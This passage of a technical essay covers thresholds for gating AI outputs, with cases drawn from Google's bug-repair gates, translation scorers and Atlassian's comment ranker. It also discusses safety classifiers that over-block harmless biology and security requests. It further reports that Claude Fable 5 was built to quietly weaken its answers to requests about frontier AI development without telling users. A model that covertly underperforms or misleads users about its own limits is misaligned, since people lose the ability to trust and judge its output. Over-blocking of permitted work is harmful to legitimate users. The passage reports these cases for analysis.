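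The main weakness of choosing the top-scoring output is that the system releases it even when every sample is bad. On requests so hard that only 2% of samples are good, all ten samples are bad 82% of the time. The gate in the first table releases a bad output on 60% of such requests and nothing on 29%. A system can combine the two rules, as Rho and Lee do, by taking the top-scoring output and releasing it only if its score passes a threshold.

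For the diffusion models, generating four complete answers and taking the top-scoring one gave 44.9% average accuracy, compared with 43.4% for selective regeneration, but used about four times the compute of a single attempt on every benchmark. The gap was wider with a stronger, instruction-tuned model, at 49.8% compared with 44.8%.

The right number of samples varies greatly between requests, even when a reliable but expensive test makes the final decision. The search algorithm of Dughmi and colleagues therefore increases the number of samples and tests step by step. It solved every problem that had at least one correct sample. The cheapest fixed plan that did the same cost 2.9 times as much on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on competitive programming.

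## What a wrong threshold costs

Few operators have measured both how many good outputs a strict threshold withholds and how many bad outputs a lax one releases. Google measured both for a program that repairs bugs in Google's code, and *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results at several levels of strictness.

### Google's two gates for program repair

The generator is an AI agent that reads a bug report, searches and edits the code, runs tests and proposes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A developer has to review every patch, so bad ones waste the developer's time.

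Before the agent starts, one gate uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reads the bug report and a description of the agent's tools and predicts the outcome in one word, "success" or "failure". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "success", and the agent attempts the repair only if the score is at least 0.5. The prompt also lists five signs of an easy bug, such as a report that points to the faulty code. On the bugs that passed the gate, 21% of the agent's attempts succeeded with this list in the prompt and 17% without it.

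The other gate judges the finished patch:

1. Ordinary software checks remove patches that don't build, that break existing tests, or that failed the last test the agent ran.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. It sees the bug report and the original version of the files that the patch changes, but not the true fix.
3. The model then reads the patch, the test results and the specification, and gives a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation.
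4. A "no" scores zero. For a "yes", the score comes from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that the model gave to the tokens of its response:

$$s = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big).$$

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It measures how much probability the model assigned to its own wording, not the probability that the patch is correct, but it still ranked patches usefully. The gate can accept every "yes", or only patches that score in the top 25% or top 10%.

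Cambronero and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs. They counted a patch as good if it passed a hidden test that the original code failed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported rates, assuming the system picks one remaining attempt at random for each remaining bug.

| Gates | Bugs remaining | Success rate of one attempt | Expected successes | Expected failures |
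|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Before the attempt only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Both, accepting every "yes" | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Both, top 25% of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Both, top 10% of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The success rate rises almost fivefold, but developers get about 6 good patches instead of 20. The final tightening of the threshold, from 25 bugs to 12, removes roughly four failures for each success it loses. This is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad patch is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a good one. The 53% success rate is also uncertain because it is an average over just 12 bugs.

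Most of the loss happens at the gate that screens bugs before the agent attempts them. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 tries, but the reported rates imply that this gate let through only 17 of them. The 30 it rejected were only somewhat harder, as the agent fixed them in about 39% of its attempts, compared with 47% for the 17 it kept. But the gate also rejected 106 of the 127 bugs that the agent never fixed.

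The gate on finished patches also rejects many good ones. Without any gate, 11% of attempts produced a correct patch. When this was the only gate, the share of attempts that produced a correct patch and passed was lower by 2 percentage points if the gate accepted every "yes", by 4 if it accepted only the top 25%, and by 7 if it accepted only the top 10%. The strictest setting therefore rejected at least half of the correct patches.

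Averaged over bugs, a correct patch had a 54% chance of passing at the most lenient setting, 36% at the middle one and 16% at the strictest. But when Cambronero and colleagues pooled all patches, the most lenient setting passed 76% of the correct ones. The pooled figure gives more weight to bugs that the agent fixes often, so the gate probably does worst on the rare good patches for hard bugs. (The two figures may also treat the build and test checks differently.)

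Some bad patches pass even at the strictest setting. One bug report asked for a number's decimal places to be removed in a particular case, but the agent removed them in every case. The model's specification omitted the same condition, so the gate accepted the patch.

The gate was also used on patches for 198 null pointer exceptions (crashes that occur when a program follows a reference to nothing) from a live deployment. People judged the patches, and the share they found acceptable rose from 38% to 62% at the strictest setting. Accepting every "yes" hardly improved on the ordinary checks.

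The learned gate did not help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordinating. Each of the 17 data races came with a test that reproduced the bug. Keeping only the patches that passed this test multiplied the share of acceptable patches by 3.11. Adding the learned gate lowered that factor to between 2.43 and 3.04, depending on the threshold. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that many patches stop the race by adding a lock and so pass both the test and the gate, but that developers reject them if the lock holds up too much other code. If so, no threshold would help, because the scorer doesn't measure the flaw that developers care about.

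### What each kind of mistake costs

In program repair, a lax gate mostly wastes review time. Suppose each review takes ten minutes. With no gates, developers spend about 29 hours to find 20 good patches. With both gates at the strictest setting, they spend two hours and find 6. The gates save 27 hours but lose 13 or 14 good patches, so reviewing everything is better if a good patch saves a developer more than about two hours.

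This assumes that developers keep reading carefully when almost nine patches in ten are bad. Cambronero and colleagues expect bad patches to erode trust in automated changes. A lax gate could then lose good patches too, because developers would dismiss them without reading them properly. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, which could easily matter more than the review time.

If no one reviews the outputs, each false accept reaches a user. The harm depends on what the user does with it, and can range from an evening wasted on a bad film to a death from a wrong drug dose.

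If a system retries after each rejection, a strict gate makes it slower and more expensive. The previous section compared a looser gate, which passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, with a stricter gate, which passes 50% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. On requests where 30% of samples are good, the system makes an average of 2.4 attempts before an output passes the looser gate and 5.4 before one passes the stricter gate. At ten seconds per attempt, the average wait rises from 24 seconds to 54.

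The cost of a false reject also depends on what the user gets instead. Safety classifiers provide the clearest evidence of this.

### Over-blocking by safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a gate whose measure of quality is harmlessness. Many also screen the user's request, so a false reject can block a harmless question before the generator answers it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with no statistically significant rise in refusals on real traffic. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), about a successor system, reports that the original classifiers had a 0.38% refusal rate on real traffic and required 23% more compute, and that both limited how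 practical the system was to deploy.

When harmful requests are rare, even a refusal rate of 0.38% can mean that most refused requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifiers refuse 3,800, including 95 of the harmful ones. Over 97% of the refused requests are then harmless.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a way to make false alarms less harmful. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some extra compute, so the small classifier's threshold can be much stricter than if each alarm led to a refusal.

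The best-documented case of an over-strict setting is that of the safeguard classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged at launch, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

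For biologists, the share was far higher than 5%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false rejects, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests.

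By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology requests the first version blocked were probably harmless. But the 85% figure doesn't isolate the effect of a looser threshold, because the retrained classifier was also better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The figure also counts fallbacks, not errors. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't say how often it misses them.

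Whether the launch setting was a mistake depends on the alternative. If Anthropic would otherwise have held Fable back, biologists lost very little from the strict gate, because they would have had only the older model either way. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched with a narrower classifier, the strict gate delayed their access to a better model by two months, in return for a reduction in risk that nobody has measured.

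The same gate affected independent tests by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked. When Vals AI counted those blocks as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

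The gate made the same decisions with or without a fallback model. On this exam, a false reject barely lowered the score if the weaker model answered instead, but it lost a whole correct answer if no model did. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, while developers who reached Fable through its API had to enable the fallback. Without it, they got a refusal, and the same threshold lost them many more correct answers.

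In a small pseudonymous test, *fable5 classifier fpr*, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 blocked none. The 36% rate overstates the problem for ordinary users, because the author chose most of the subjects for being in or near the restricted areas. Thirty of the questions were on virology and computer security, where blocks are easier to justify than on high-school biology.

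Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes how a false reject can lower a user's opinion of a model. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted Fable to plan a rewrite of it in another programming language. Patro had already moved several other programs to new languages with older Claude models. The classifiers rejected the detailed request at once and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro concluded that Fable was not useful for research-level work in computer science, though nothing in the account suggests that Fable would have done the job badly.

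One rejection can also affect people who didn't send the request. OpenAI warns in the documentation for its cybersecurity models that it may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the suspension may cover the whole organization. A false alarm about one employee could then block everyone's legitimate work. The documentation doesn't include the thresholds or how often this happens.

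### Why false rejects are harder to see

A false accept leaves evidence because someone receives the bad output and may complain or undo it, but a false reject often leaves nothing to inspect, and the system logs it the same way as a correct rejection. This one-sided feedback also distorts automatic threshold updates.

Cambronero and colleagues could count false rejects only because they had a hidden test for each of the 174 bugs, including those the gate rejected. The null pointer bugs had no such tests, so team members judged patches that no code owner had reviewed.

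When rejections drive users away, the rejection rate can fall, and an operator could easily mistake this for progress. Suppose 5% of a product's sessions come from biologists, and the gate rejects an output in all of those sessions and in no others. If half of the biologists stop using the product, the share of sessions with a rejection falls from 5% to 2.6%, although the gate is as strict as before.

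An average can also make the harm from a gate look negligible. Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when Vals AI counted blocked requests as failures, because most of Vals AI's tests don't involve biology or cybersecurity.

False rejects are hardest to see when the operator hides them. Fable 5's system card, the technical document released with it, disclosed that the model would recognize requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", according to the headline of Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

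When the limit is hidden, a developer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard triggered, so every weak answer becomes suspect, including those the gate didn't affect. Making the fallback visible let users notice false rejects, report them and switch to another tool, but it didn't reduce how many occurred.

### How one threshold burdens groups unequally

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) shows that declining to answer when confidence is low can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones and colleagues call this failure insidious because average accuracy usually improves, so the system appears to work well unless someone checks each group separately.

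Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests come from group A, where the scorer works well and the gate passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. The other 100 come from group B, where the scorer works poorly and the gate passes 50% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones.

| | Good outputs before the gate | Good outputs among those released | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88.9% | 97.3% | 82% |
| Group B | 60.0% | 55.6% | 54% |
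| Everyone | 86.0% | 94.5% | 79% |

The average improves by more than eight points, but group B gets fewer answers than before, and a larger share of them are wrong. A gate lowers the quality of what a group receives whenever it passes a larger share of that group's bad outputs than of its good ones.

A gate can serve groups unequally even when its scorer works equally well for all of them. For example, a gate might pass 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones in each of two groups, while the generator is right 80% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second. Among released outputs, 94.7% would be good for the first group and 75% for the second, which narrows the gap from 40 points to about 20. But the first group would get an answer to 76% of its requests and the second to only 48%. Jones and colleagues found that declining to answer can work well if the underlying model is equally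 accurate for all groups, and they left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

The 2026 evidence on language models concerns subjects and writing styles, not demographic groups. The burden of Fable 5's classifiers falls almost entirely on people working in a few fields. Google's gate on bug reports favours detailed ones. Accepted reports averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 words that looked like names from the code, compared with 772 and 3.0 for rejected reports. This is partly reasonable, since a vague report is harder to act on. But newcomers and people outside the engineering team probably write more of the vague reports, so they may get less help from the agent, though Cambronero and colleagues don't report who filed the bugs.

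An operator can use different thresholds for different groups, as Uber does for comments in different programming languages. Similarly, Anthropic has used a verification program to give life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards. This helps people who can prove their profession, but students, patients and amateurs with equally harmless questions still face the stricter safeguards.

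### When the threshold hardly matters

Some systems work about equally well over a wide range of thresholds. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. After each answer, the model checks its work using five prompts, such as one asking whether the image supports the answer and one telling it to search for mistakes. The score is the average probability of a "yes". If the score is at least 0.5, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it has the model reason through the question again.

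Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold for a 3-billion-parameter model and describe its accuracy as relatively stable on all five benchmarks, with 0.5 the best setting on each. The gate was not accurate enough to explain this stability, since only about 77% of its decisions to accept or rethink were correct at the default threshold.

Like the diffusion models that regenerate low-scoring blocks of text, the system always returns an answer. It makes at most three attempts and returns the third whatever its score. A false reject therefore adds a round of thinking and some risk that the model abandons a correct answer.

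One example shows how little the exact threshold can matter. Asked for a percentage from a financial table, the model answered 1.39%, then 2.52%, then the correct 3.14%, with scores of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.82. Any threshold above 0.44 produces the correct answer, even 0.95, because the system returns the third answer when all three fail. A threshold of 0.4 would have accepted the second answer, which was wrong.

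More generally, raising a threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ affects only the outputs with scores in between. Let $\bar q$ be the share of those outputs that are good, and let $C_{FA}$ and $C_{FR}$ be the costs of a false accept and a false reject, as before. The average cost per output changes by

$$P(\tau \le s < \tau')\,\big[\bar q\, C_{FR} - (1-\bar q)\, C_{FA}\big].$$

The change is small in any of three situations:

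- Few outputs score between the two thresholds. This was true of most of the citation checkers in HALLMARK, whose scores clustered on a few values.
- The outputs in between are close to the break-even point, so that the harm from the bad ones roughly cancels the benefit of the good ones. This happens near the best threshold, where small errors in either direction do little damage.
- Both kinds of mistake are cheap, as when the system always returns an answer in the end.

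None of these held for Google's gates, which withhold patches for good and released far fewer as the threshold rose.

A poorly chosen threshold may have other drawbacks even when it doesn't change accuracy. A higher threshold makes a system like that of Zhu and colleagues spend longer reasoning, but their threshold test reports only accuracy. The test also scores a confident wrong answer the same as any other failure. If the system could decline to answer after three failed attempts, the threshold would determine how many wrong answers reach users, and benchmark accuracy would no longer be enough to choose the threshold.

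## When the same scorer meets new domains or a new generator

A gate can stop working even if its scorer and threshold don't change. Users may start asking about other subjects or in other languages, or the operator may install a new generator. Error rates measured before the change may no longer apply.

### Three changes that look alike

Take again the gate that passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, on 1,000 outputs of which 700 are good. Three different things can happen to it:

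- Good outputs become rarer, for instance because requests get harder.
- All scores move up or down together, and good outputs outscore bad ones as often as before.
- The scorer loses its ability to rank, so good outputs no longer tend to score higher than bad ones.

The table gives an example of each. The pass rates in the last two rows are invented so that every change leads to the same coverage.

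| | Good outputs in 1,000 | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Released | Share of released that are good | Share of withheld that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 700 | 90% | 20% | 690 | 91% | 23% |
| Good outputs become rarer | 300 | 90% | 20% | 410 | 66% | 5% |
| All scores fall | 700 | 56% | 6% | 410 | 96% | 52% |
| Ranking ability lost | 700 | 41% | 41% | 410 | 70% | 70% |

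Coverage falls from 69% to 41% in every case, so an operator who watches only coverage can't tell which repair is needed. If good outputs have become rarer, raising the threshold restores precision but lowers coverage further. If all scores have fallen, the operator should lower the threshold. If the scorer can't rank the outputs by quality, no threshold helps, and the operator needs to retrain or replace the scorer.

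Labelling released outputs only partly answers the question, because it would take well over a thousand labels to distinguish 66% from 70%. Labelling withheld outputs is much more informative, because about 3 out of 50 would be good in the first case, 26 in the second and 35 in the third.

The scores of good and bad outputs can also rise together, which is more dangerous because coverage goes up and the product seems to improve. If the gate now passes 97% of 700 good outputs and 50% of 300 bad ones, it releases 829 outputs, 150 of them bad, up from 60.

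Calibration doesn't protect against a change in the share of good outputs. Suppose that share moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, while good outputs and bad outputs each keep their old distribution of scores. If $q$ was the probability that an output with a given score is good, the new probability $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When the share drops from 70% to 30%, the last factor is 0.18, and a score that used to correspond to a 90% probability now corresponds to 62%. An operator can estimate the new share from a small labelled sample and use the formula to correct the probability at every score.

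### New subjects

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on SQuAD mixed half and half with one of five other datasets. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right on about 80% of the SQuAD questions and 45% of the others.

Right answers were also much rarer on the other datasets, averaging 39% compared with 81% on SQuAD. That difference alone would lower 80% to 37% under the formula above, so it is more than enough to explain the drop.

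The confidences still ranked answers well when all the questions came from one source. They ranked badly when sources were mixed, because a familiar question and an unfamiliar one could have the same confidence but very different chances of being answered correctly. A gate that serves several domains can therefore have a ranking problem that doesn't appear when each domain is tested separately.

Kamath and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities to predict whether the model is right. They trained it on SQuAD and one of the other datasets, then tested it on a dataset it had not seen. At 80% accuracy, coverage (the share of questions answered) was 56% with the classifier, compared with 48% with the model's raw confidence. A version trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%. Leaving out the passage length, which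 differs a lot between datasets, lowered coverage to 52%. A perfect scorer would have reached 75%.

The question-answering model in that work is now old, but newer models have similar trouble. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The score was the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer was correct, recalibrated on labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer 0.75, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when confidence was above 75%.

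A gate calibrated on TriviaQA scored lower on PopQA than a simple prompt that told the models to give only an answer or "I abstain". That prompt made the models decline about nine in ten questions. With labels from the test questions, the gate clearly beat the prompt when declining earned 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain when declining earned 0.75.

*HalluScan* (2026) found hallucinations in 93% of answers to scientific questions but only 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned on domains with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions.

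These F1 scores are weak evidence about the detectors, though, because a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The commonsense set also contained only five hallucinations, so any F1 there depends on a handful of answers.

A transferred threshold can also be so strict that the gate releases nothing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated thresholds with a statistical guarantee on one dataset and applied them to another. When thresholds were transferred from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, both sets of multiple-choice questions, the gate released no answers from the Qwen and Gemma models. The same happened between two sets of open questions, even when labelled examples from the new set were added. The paper concludes that open-domain question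 answering is structurally unsuited to transferring thresholds, but a single pair of datasets can't establish that.

Thresholds sometimes transfer between benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for factual claims on one benchmark, LongFact, and applied them to another, FactScore. The trade-off between errors and coverage got worse, but error rates stayed roughly in line with their targets, especially when the targets were low. This may have worked because both benchmarks test factual claims in long answers.

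Confidence scores seem to become much less useful as new text gets further from the training data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On text like the training data, the models made errors in 34% of sentences, and keeping only the 40% with the highest confidence cut this to below 2%. On moderately different text, the error rate fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only when a small share of sentences was kept. On very different text, about 95% of sentences had errors, and no score separated out a usefully large group of correct ones.

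When good outputs are rare, a gate can release mostly bad ones even if its scorer is as accurate as before. Suppose the gate in the table still passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If only 5% of outputs are good, it releases more than four bad outputs for every good one.

### Languages

Translation provides the best evidence on whether equal scores mean equal quality. Its scorers, called quality estimation models, take a source text and its translation and predict how good the translation is.

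*XQ-MEval* (2026) compares nine languages using translations with matched errors. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into correct translations, and native speakers checked that each insertion was an error and changed nothing else in the sentence. Combining these errors gave translations with one to five each. The table shows the average scores from COMETKiwi-23, a widely used quality estimation model, for four of the languages.

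| Serious errors | French | German | Chinese | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 38.5 | 46.6 | 55.8 |

With a threshold of 62, a gate would release the average Sinhala translation with two serious errors and withhold the average German one with one. The previous version, COMETKiwi-22, was much more consistent, and its average scores for translations with three errors ranged only from 62.0 to 67.7 across all nine languages. Even so, a Japanese translation with three errors scored about as high as a German one with two.

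The errors are artificial, and real systems also make other kinds. But the paper also reports similar differences between the scores of comparable real translations into German and Russian.

As a remedy, *XQ-MEval* subtracts each language's average score and divides by that language's standard deviation. On real translations into German and Spanish, this raised the correlation between COMETKiwi-23's ranking of translation systems and the human ranking only from 0.45 to 0.47. The averages came from translations whose errors were matched across languages, so an operator who computed them from live traffic would also subtract real differences in quality, as happened when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average.

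LLM judges have the same problem. *MuRating* (2025) had GPT-4o rate the quality of the same texts in Arabic and Spanish on a scale from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore the language. The two ratings agreed fairly well for very good and very bad texts but differed considerably for texts rated between 3 and 6. The translations may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a gate with a threshold of 5 would accept many texts in one language and reject their equivalents in the other.

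One answer is to set a separate threshold for each language. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a separate scorer and threshold for each translation direction, so English to Lao and Lao to English would each have their own. Uber applies the same idea by setting separate thresholds for programming languages.

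Ibrahim and colleagues tested nine scorers on professional translations in 41,412 directions. The scorer that most often gave the highest average score did so in only 40% of directions. In 18.3% of directions, all nine gave an average below 0.5. A gate with a single threshold of 0.5 would reject many of these translations, and nearly all of those rejections would be mistakes.

The scorers did better when their documentation listed the target language as supported. One small Qwen model averaged 0.65 when only the target language was listed and 0.41 when only the source language was. This makes sense, since the scorer has to judge whether the translation reads well.

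The test included only good translations, so it can reveal false rejects but not false accepts. A scorer that gave every translation a perfect 1.0 would rank first in every direction. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that high scores on this test don't guarantee that a scorer would reject bad translations. An operator would still need labelled bad translations in each direction to set the thresholds they propose, and nobody has them for most of the 41,412 directions.

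### When the scorer can't see the errors that matter

A scorer can lose much of its ability to rank translations when it is applied to localisation, the translation of product texts such as menus and manuals. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested COMETKiwi-22 and an LLM judge on localisation texts whose translations professional editors had corrected. Both scorers identified the preferred translation much less reliably on these texts than on a standard public benchmark.

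Their examples show why a new threshold would not help. French typography requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, and COMETKiwi gave the same score, 84.83, with and without it. Another source sentence had a blank for the reader to fill in. The correct German translation kept the blank and scored 78.89, while one that filled it with an invented word scored 84.20. Any threshold between those scores would reject the correct translation and accept the wrong one.

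Hämmerl and colleagues retrained the scorer on the editors' corrections. They used 10,000 translations scored mainly by how closely they matched the corrected version, and 5,000 pairs of translations before and after correction. They also changed how the model splits text so that it could detect special spaces. These changes closed much of the gap, but rare problems such as wrong digits in long numbers needed extra artificial examples.

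Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, argues that quality estimation is more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation is, because data with human quality labels is scarce. The resulting wrong scores send good translations to human reviewers unnecessarily.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, has described what happened when it used its gate on new code and with a new generator. A language model writes review comments on proposed code changes, and a scorer called the comment ranker selects which ones to post. The ranker is a version of ModernBERT, a small open model for classifying text, and its only input is the text of the comment.

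Atlassian trained the ranker to predict whether the code's author would change the line a comment was about. The ranker gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, and the system posts those above a threshold that Atlassian chose by A/B testing. The main measure of success is the share of posted comments followed by such a change, which Atlassian calls the code resolution rate. The rate for human reviewers' comments is about 45%.

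Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories (collections of code). When it extended the reviewer to all its internal repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40% to about 33%. Atlassian then retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from the wider set, and the rate returned to about 40%.

Atlassian attributes the drop to the narrow training data. That is plausible, but a lower share of useful comments could have produced the same drop without any fault in the ranker. If 20% of the generated comments led to changes in the original repositories and just under 16% did in the wider set, the resolution rate would fall from 40% to 33% even if the ranker's error rates stayed the same. The recovery shows that retraining helped, but not which problem it solved. Atlassian also doesn't say whether it adjusted the threshold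 at the same time.

The rate stayed about the same when Atlassian switched the generator from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, both overall and within categories such as bugs and readability. Atlassian had expected a drop because the ranker had learned only from GPT-4o's comments. It concludes that the ranker is "largely agnostic" to the model that writes the comments.

This account comes from the operator, which sells the product, and gives no sample sizes or error rates for the switch. A steady resolution rate also doesn't show that the gate's error rates stayed the same. If the new generator wrote more useful comments but the gate passed a larger share of its useless ones, the two effects could have cancelled out.

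### A stronger generator

Iyengar found that kind of rise in false accepts. Nineteen reward models scored answers to MATH-500 problems written by two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With the threshold held fixed, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the stronger generator more often than wrong answers from the weaker one.

Iyengar then re-tuned the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what one would expect by chance. The reward models had therefore been giving the stronger model's answers higher scores in general, which a higher threshold corrected. They had not become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

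The operator can set the new threshold using only a sample of good outputs from the new generator, but still has to check some bad ones to learn the false accept rate.

Ordinary software tests can't be adjusted this way, because a program either passes or fails. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This may be because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

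This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found on the same benchmark that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar even presents the result as a replication of theirs. Both findings can be true, because the two rates have different denominators. Iyengar's is the share of wrong answers that pass, while theirs is the share of passing answers that are wrong. In this invented example, every right answer passes:

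| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40 | 30 |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | 5% | 30% |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 17% | 3% |

A wrong answer from the stronger generator is six times as likely to pass the gate as one from the weaker generator, but users of the stronger generator see far fewer wrong answers because it produces so few.

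A smaller upgrade can leave users worse off. Suppose a new generator raises the share of good outputs from 80% to 85%, but the gate's false accept rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If 90% of good outputs pass in both cases, the share of released outputs that are bad rises from 2.7% to 3.8%. In general, precision of acceptance improves only if the odds of a good output grow by a larger factor than the ratio of the pass rate for bad outputs to the pass rate for good outputs does. Iyengar therefore advises measuring the scorer's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

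A scorer that reads the generator's internal activations may need more than a new threshold when the generator changes. *CHORD* (2026) trained three such hallucination detectors on each of three models of similar size, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained on, but its AUROC dropped to near chance on the other two. The detectors still ran without an error message, because the three models have activations of the same length.

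This is probably because each network encodes information differently, so a pattern that signals a hallucination in one model can be unrelated to hallucination in another. Atlassian's ranker takes ordinary text as input, which looks much the same whichever model wrote it, and this may explain why the ranker still worked with a new generator. An operator who uses a probe should expect to train a new one for each generator.

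## When the scorer or its underlying model is replaced

When an operator upgrades the scorer or a provider updates it, the gate's error rates can change even if the requests and the generator stay the same. The clearest way to measure this is to give the old and new scorers the same items, so that any difference in the scores comes from the scorers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares older and newer versions of LLM judges. Three pairs of judges (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) used the same prompt to score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated the submissions' soundness and identified flaws. All six judges are open-weight models, so no provider could change them during the experiment.

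### Three ways the scores can change

Zhang and Yang describe version $v$ of a judge as a function that turns an item $x$ into a score:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ lists how well the item does on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight the judge gives to each criterion, $b_v$ is a constant, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. An upgrade can change any of these:

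- If only $b_v$ changes, the scale's origin moves. All scores rise or fall together, and the items stay in the same order.
- If the weights $w_v$ change, some items swap places.
- If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, most items get the same score and the judge no longer distinguishes between them.

The table shows each failure on six invented outputs, with a gate that releases anything scoring at least 6.

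| Output | Old scorer | Origin moves | Order changes | Scores collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Released at a threshold of 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E | A, C, D | all six |
| Released if the gate takes the top half | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, D | any three |

When the order changes in this example, the average score is still 5.5 and the gate still releases three outputs. An operator who watches only those two numbers would not notice that D has replaced B.

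### What three judge upgrades did

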